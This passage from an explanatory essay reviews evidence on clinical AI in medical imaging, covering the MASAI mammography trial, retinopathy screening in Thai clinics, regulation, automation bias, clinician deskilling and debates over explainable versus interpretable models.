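The system could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with the same AUC for individual breasts, 0.98, as on the past mammograms. But the level of its scores had changed, probably partly because of new machines. There was already a sign of this in the past mammograms, where the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer model, compared with 6.3% on the older model. Only 4,692 women had been imaged on the newer model, too few to change the overall average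 much.

A silent run of a few weeks can't measure accuracy precisely. This one included 73 cancers found by screening, and the team could not yet know which other women would develop symptoms later. The team therefore monitored the recall rate, which can show that something has changed but not whether the extra women recalled have cancer.

The project also ran into practical obstacles. Eight of the nine screening services the team interviewed used paper to pass cases from one reader to the next, which doesn't work when one of the readers is software. The national computer system also required a reason for each recall, and the classifier didn't provide one.

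Hospitals can use the results of a silent trial to choose settings and prepare safety documents, as an NHS team did with chest X-ray software in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026). However, there is no agreed way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that teams vary greatly in how they run them and what they measure.

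Silent runs also don't show what doctors would do with the results. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 3,856 scans of arteries in the head without seeing an AI program's findings. The program detected 84.6% of the aneurysms, or bulges in the artery wall, while the radiologists detected 71.8%. The program found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported.

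The published percentages imply that the reference standard included only aneurysms that the program or the radiologists had found, so both sensitivities are probably too high. They also imply about 46 false alarms from the program and 11 from the radiologists. Patients would benefit only if radiologists accepted most of the program's 55 correct findings and rejected most of its 46 wrong ones. Researchers have to show radiologists the program's findings to learn whether they would.

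### The MASAI trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' doctors use the tool, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the tool and how staff used it. An accurate tool doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

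Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials, 81% of which had a positive main result, but unsuccessful trials may be less likely to be published. MASAI, one of the largest imaging trials, ran in the Swedish breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

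Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

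The main question was whether more cancers would go undetected at screening. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines the figures from Gommers and colleagues with detection rates that Sánchez gives from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
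|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Before the trial, the team had decided to count AI support as no worse if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The evidence is too weak to support Live Science's statement that AI support reduced the number of interval cancers.

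The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, and specificity was no lower. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, mostly because a single radiologist read most of the mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without it.

The sensitivity figure leaves out cancers that nobody had found by the end of follow-up. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones were probably present in the other group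 too, but still undiagnosed.

Some of those cancers would have grown, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding them leads to needless treatment, a harm known as overdiagnosis. Both kinds raise the calculated sensitivity. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless. As Sánchez points out, MASAI was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for mortality, but the trial found no clear reduction in that rate.

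In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the 80.5% is a result for the program and radiologists together. It isn't evidence that the classifier alone is better than radiologists. The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk scores, which guided how much effort radiologists spent on each mammogram, from the effect of the marks, which showed them where to look.

Its results also apply to only one version of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares that version with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%, so under MASAI's rules fewer cancers would depend on a single radiologist. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version will probably work at least as well, but MASAI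 did not test it.

### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had problems in Thailand that did not show up in its accuracy figures. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes.

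For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The system's developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality rather than guess from them. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

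Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses spent time retaking pictures, and were frustrated when they could see no disease in a picture that the system had rejected. The system analysed the images on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

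In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing rejected photographs together with the patient's records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported accuracy results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. Three American retina specialists set the reference standard by adjudication.

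| Retinopathy that threatens sight | System | Thai retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The system missed about 86 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, and the specialists missed about 152. This study and the paper by Beede and colleagues probably describe largely the same deployment, rather than early trouble followed by later success. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, ending before Beede and colleagues published their findings, and Beede describes the fieldwork as taking place alongside a study of the system's performance. A system can read usable photographs better than specialists do and still send patients on unnecessary trips when the photographs are poor.

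The accuracy study had no comparison group without the system, so it can't show whether the system reduced sight loss. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) says that the expected benefits, such as more patients following up referrals made on the spot, remained unproven. Better screening may achieve little where patients can't get treatment. Retina specialists checked every image during the study, but the Thai programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the system might work differently in routine use.

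### What regulators require

Regulators mainly check whether a product is safe and performs as its maker claims. MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that neither US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance nor Europe's CE mark explicitly required evidence that an AI product improves patients' outcomes. Most imaging software still doesn't need a randomised trial like MASAI to reach the market by the usual routes.

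In the United States, most such products use the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of product needs more evidence. Sánchez describes the main trial of a system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist checking the result. In 900 people with diabetes, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met accuracy targets set in advance for the FDA. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, in which the maker assembles evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended.

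After release, the rules also require American makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as certain malfunctions. The European regulation also requires makers to collect and review performance data for as long as a product is in use. Incident reports alone could easily miss a gradual loss of accuracy, because few people would attribute a cancer found two years after a screening to a software fault.

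Updating a classifier creates another problem, because the regulator assessed the earlier version. A 2022 American law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what the maker may change and how it will test each change. Kelly and colleagues expect moderate shifts to need only a new threshold, as in London, but bigger changes in imaging equipment may require retraining. They want such plans to support continuous monitoring.

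Little is known about how well hospitals do this monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI tools in use, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and a way to withdraw a failing model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

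## What trust in such a system can rest on

Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a doctor, who should catch the classifier's mistakes. That is difficult if the classifier makes fewer mistakes than the doctor. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the classifier is right on 95% of cases, the expert is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 140 of every 1,000 cases, and the classifier is right in 95 of those, or 68%.

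An expert who overrides the classifier in every disagreement brings accuracy back down to 90%. One who never overrides it keeps accuracy at 95% but catches none of its 50 errors. The expert is wrong in 95 disagreements and right in only 45, so to improve on the classifier, the expert has to override it at a rate more than twice as high when right as when wrong.

Experts can manage this if they know when they are likely to be right. Suppose this expert feels sure about 800 of the 1,000 cases and gets 98% of those right, but only 58% of the other 200.

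| Whose answer counts when they disagree | Correct answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always the expert's | 900 |
| Always the classifier's | 950 |
| The expert's if the expert feels sure, otherwise the classifier's | 974 |
| Whichever is right (impossible in practice) | 995 |

The gain from pairing a doctor with a classifier depends on the two making different mistakes. If the classifier has learned errors that its labellers shared, a doctor who makes the same errors will agree with it when both are wrong, and a rule for settling disagreements won't catch those cases.

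### Pairing people with classifiers

People and classifiers seem to make different mistakes, even when the classifiers learn from people's labels. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained 13 classifiers on small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. They used three sets of human labels, which were 82% to 83% accurate and contained people's real mistakes rather than errors added by researchers. All 13 classifiers were more accurate than each set of labels, scoring 84.5% to 90.0% on other photographs. A majority vote of the three human labels was still better, at 91.0%.

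The team then paired one classifier, which was 85.0% accurate, with different partners and counted how often at least one of the two was right.

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | At least one of the two right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of human labels | 81.9% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Another classifier | 90.0% | 92.3% | 98.5% |

The human partner was less accurate than the second classifier but more useful, because the two classifiers shared so many of their mistakes. This remained true when the team trained the classifiers on different people's labels or gave them different designs.

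Nobody in a clinic knows in advance whether the classifier or the person is right, so Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that anyone could apply. It uses the human label whenever the classifier's confidence is low. This improved accuracy more than combining two classifiers did. The test used everyday photographs, which are much easier to classify than medical images. But it also met a condition that matters in medicine, because the people labelled the photographs without seeing the classifier's answer and so could not be influenced by it.

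### How radiologists combine advice with their own judgement

Radiologists who see a classifier's answer may not benefit from it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a classifier's estimated probabilities of disease. The classifier's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its estimates and theirs would have given an AUC of 0.88.

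Showing radiologists the classifier's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, although it moved their own estimates 18% closer to the classifier's and slowed the radiologists by about 4%. The classifier's estimates helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the classifier did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

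To explain the result, the team fitted an equation for how people update an opinion:

log(odds after the advice) = b × log(strength of the classifier's evidence) + d × log(odds before the advice)

The strength of the classifier's evidence is how many times more common its score is among diseased patients than among healthy ones, counting only patients who look the same to the radiologist. The radiologists gave roughly the right weight to their own assessment but too little to the classifier's evidence. They also treated its score as independent of their own assessment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

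Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The classifier then gives a score that is four times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. If the score were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if it only reflects the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving advice too little weight loses part of its benefit but never makes decisions worse than having no advice, whereas counting the same evidence twice can.

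They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should mostly send each case either to the classifier or to a radiologist working without it. However, they measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, so the experiment can't show how often the classifier was right and these specialists were wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

In other experiments, researchers deliberately include wrong advice, and it misleads many readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at these cancers.

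Experience gives readers some protection against a system's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which software had marked harmless vessels as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way, though they gave only 30 ratings in each condition. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, cites a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions made even the most experienced readers significantly less accurate.

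These results don't contradict the finding that radiologists gave a classifier too little weight. Even readers who give good advice the right weight will do worse on the cases where it is wrong. To find out whether readers rely on the advice too much, researchers also have to count the cases where it helped, and include both kinds of case in the proportions that occur in practice.

Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment that the societies cite, suggested several safeguards to RSNA, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities isn't enough by itself, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw them and did not improve on average.

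### Explanations beside a biased model

An explanation might help a doctor recognise bad advice from an AI model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the advice came from models that the team had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

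Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction. For the model biased by age, the maps marked signs such as low bone density, well away from the lungs.

| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, and chance could account for that. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped a little but clearly did not make up the full loss. The maps were informative here, because a map that highlights bones is a good reason to distrust a diagnosis of pneumonia, but many clinicians apparently did not draw that conclusion.

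Heat maps may also add little to good advice from a model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

### Hiding doubtful predictions

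Another approach is to hide predictions likely to be wrong and tell the doctor that the model is leaving the decision to them. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming doctors then decide as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians and similar patients. The team knew the diagnoses, so it could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. The table covers only the diagnoses whose predictions the team selected for hiding.

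| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but not given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in undertreatment. When the model showed no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The effect was small among those who had already used decision-support tools at work, but the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

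A hospital that lets a classifier handle the clear cases and sends the rest to doctors therefore needs to measure how accurate the doctors are on the cases they receive. Their accuracy before the hospital introduced the classifier may be a poor guide.

### Do doctors lose skill?

A doctor can catch a classifier's mistakes only if they can read the image without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors had lost this skill at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel. Doctors there then worked with the software on some days and without it on others. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer.

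| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6 percentage points. A trial run only in the later period would have shown a gain of 2.9 points from using the software, although detection with it was no better than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this fall may have inflated the benefits reported by earlier randomised trials, in which doctors also alternated between working with and without the software.

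The cause of the drop is uncertain, because the study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies as before, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The team adjusted for age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

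A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using similar software, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
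|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found that these doctors' detection rate afterwards was no different from their rate before, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

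The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

Learning with such software may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with it later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. The evidence so far justifies checking from time to time how well doctors perform without the software, but it doesn't establish that classifiers generally erode skill.

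### Tested accuracy or understanding?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether to rely on a classifier that nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful tests of accuracy on a specific task can justify using such a classifier for that task. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked, and that convincing theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong. He concludes that demanding an explanation may deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

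The best support for this view since then comes from trials such as MASAI, which tested software and radiologists together without anyone having to explain the scores. But the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a classifier's test results can go out of date in a way that a drug trial's usually do not. The classifier's input changes with the scanner, while a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital. When Kelly and colleagues ran their mammography system at London screening services, a threshold chosen on older images recalled far too many women.

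Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, also accept systems whose workings nobody can see, but they ask for more than a good test result. They argue that trust is justified if the process that produces the answers is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes technical checks, tests under changed conditions, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures. They add that a reliable answer does not settle what a doctor ought to do for a particular patient.

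This view works better when equipment changes, because it requires a hospital to keep collecting evidence. It doesn't specify what counts as the process. The experiments with clinicians suggest that the process should include the person who reads the output, since an accurate classifier did not make the average radiologist more accurate.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about a single patient. A heat map shows only where a cue is, so people tend to assume that the network responded to whatever they would have looked for there, which can give false reassurance. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead. The 2023 experiment with biased models supports their argument, and *To explain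 or not to explain?* cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that many clinicians still want explanations, especially when a classifier disagrees with them. A reliable explanation would also be most valuable then, because the expert has to decide which answer to keep. But some interviewees pointed out that doctors often can't explain their own diagnoses either, and one researcher called doctors "black boxes too".

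The case for explanation is stronger during development. The dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, who worked on the study of five skin-lesion classifiers, says in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that finding a questionable cue gives developers a chance to correct it. Developers can examine thousands of images and test each suspicion by experiment, which a doctor can't do in a few minutes with one patient.

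### Models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but concludes that developers should instead build models whose actual calculation people can follow. She argues that an explanation that matched a network's calculation perfectly would be the whole calculation, and nobody would need the original network. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some images. If it is wrong for one image in ten, a doctor can't tell whether the present image is one of those.

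One such design for images compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. It gives each comparison a similarity score, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds them up. A doctor can see that the model classified a breast mass as suspicious because the mass's edge resembled the edge of a known cancer, and can reject the comparison if it looks wrong.

A reader can follow the sum without understanding every step. The similarity scores come from a network's representation, in which two images may be close because the same scanner took them. This kind of design also does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. In the 2025 multi-site study of an interpretable model for breast masses, every model was less accurate on external images.

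Rudin argues that developers often give up little or no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model. The evidence for this is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure, and weaker for images. If an interpretable classifier were 93% accurate and an opaque one 95%, the interpretable one would make 20 more errors per 1,000 patients, and doctors would need to catch at least 20 errors using its explanations to make up the difference. A model restricted to signs that doctors can name would also miss any useful cue they haven't discovered.

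### The patient at hand and rare failures

Much of the disagreement is about how well a test on many patients predicts the classifier's accuracy on the next one. Suppose the classifier that is 95% accurate overall is only 70% accurate for patients with a metal implant, who make up 2% of the total. An expert who is 90% accurate should usually follow it, but not for a patient with an implant. The expert can learn this from the test results for such patients, without an explanation of the score.

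*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, therefore includes the question of whether a study covered patients like their own. London's position works well if it did. It helps less if nobody has identified the group that matters, as with the pneumothorax patients without a chest drain. If an explanation had correctly shown that the classifier relied on the drain, doctors would have known to be careful with these patients before anyone had tested them separately.

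Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. A test on 10,000 patients will include only about ten with a condition that affects one in 1,000. Even if the classifier gets all ten right, its true error rate for that condition could be as high as 26%. Studying the cues a classifier uses can reveal some of these failures in advance, but it can't rule out others. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that the colour of a photograph changed melanoma scores.

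A system is easier to trust if people can check its output. When the heart-scan network of Davies and colleagues labelled a blood clot as heart muscle, an observer could see the mistake in the outline without knowing how the network had drawn it. People can't check a classifier this way if it outputs only a probability of cancer.

How much uncertainty is acceptable also depends on the consequences of acting on the result. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review which concluded that accurate but opaque systems can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification. Screening isn't always low-risk, however. A false alarm usually leads to another test that can correct it, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years.

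### Who answers for an error

The rules for assigning blame affect how doctors use a classifier. If a hospital blames doctors for following wrong advice but not for their own errors of judgement, they can avoid blame by ignoring the classifier, which in the opening example means 100 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 50. If the hospital blames doctors only for overriding correct advice, they can avoid blame by accepting everything, and their review catches no errors. Neither rule gives doctors a reason to override selectively, which would reduce the errors to 26.

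*From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends deciding before deployment whether the vendor, the institution or the clinician is accountable when a tool fails. Rudin's approach would make it easier to hold the doctor responsible, because a doctor who can follow the calculation has a fair chance of finding the mistake. If nobody can follow it, more of the responsibility should fall on the people who tested the classifier and chose to use it. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for using the classifier on a kind of patient it was never tested on, but not for missing an error that no one could have seen in the image.

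Investigating an error also requires a record of what happened. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* recommends giving doctors a short explanation and a statement of the system's limits, and storing the model's version and stated reasons in the patient's file. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that the stated reasons may be misleading, but the version number still lets an investigator rerun the same classifier on the same image and look for other patients with the same error.
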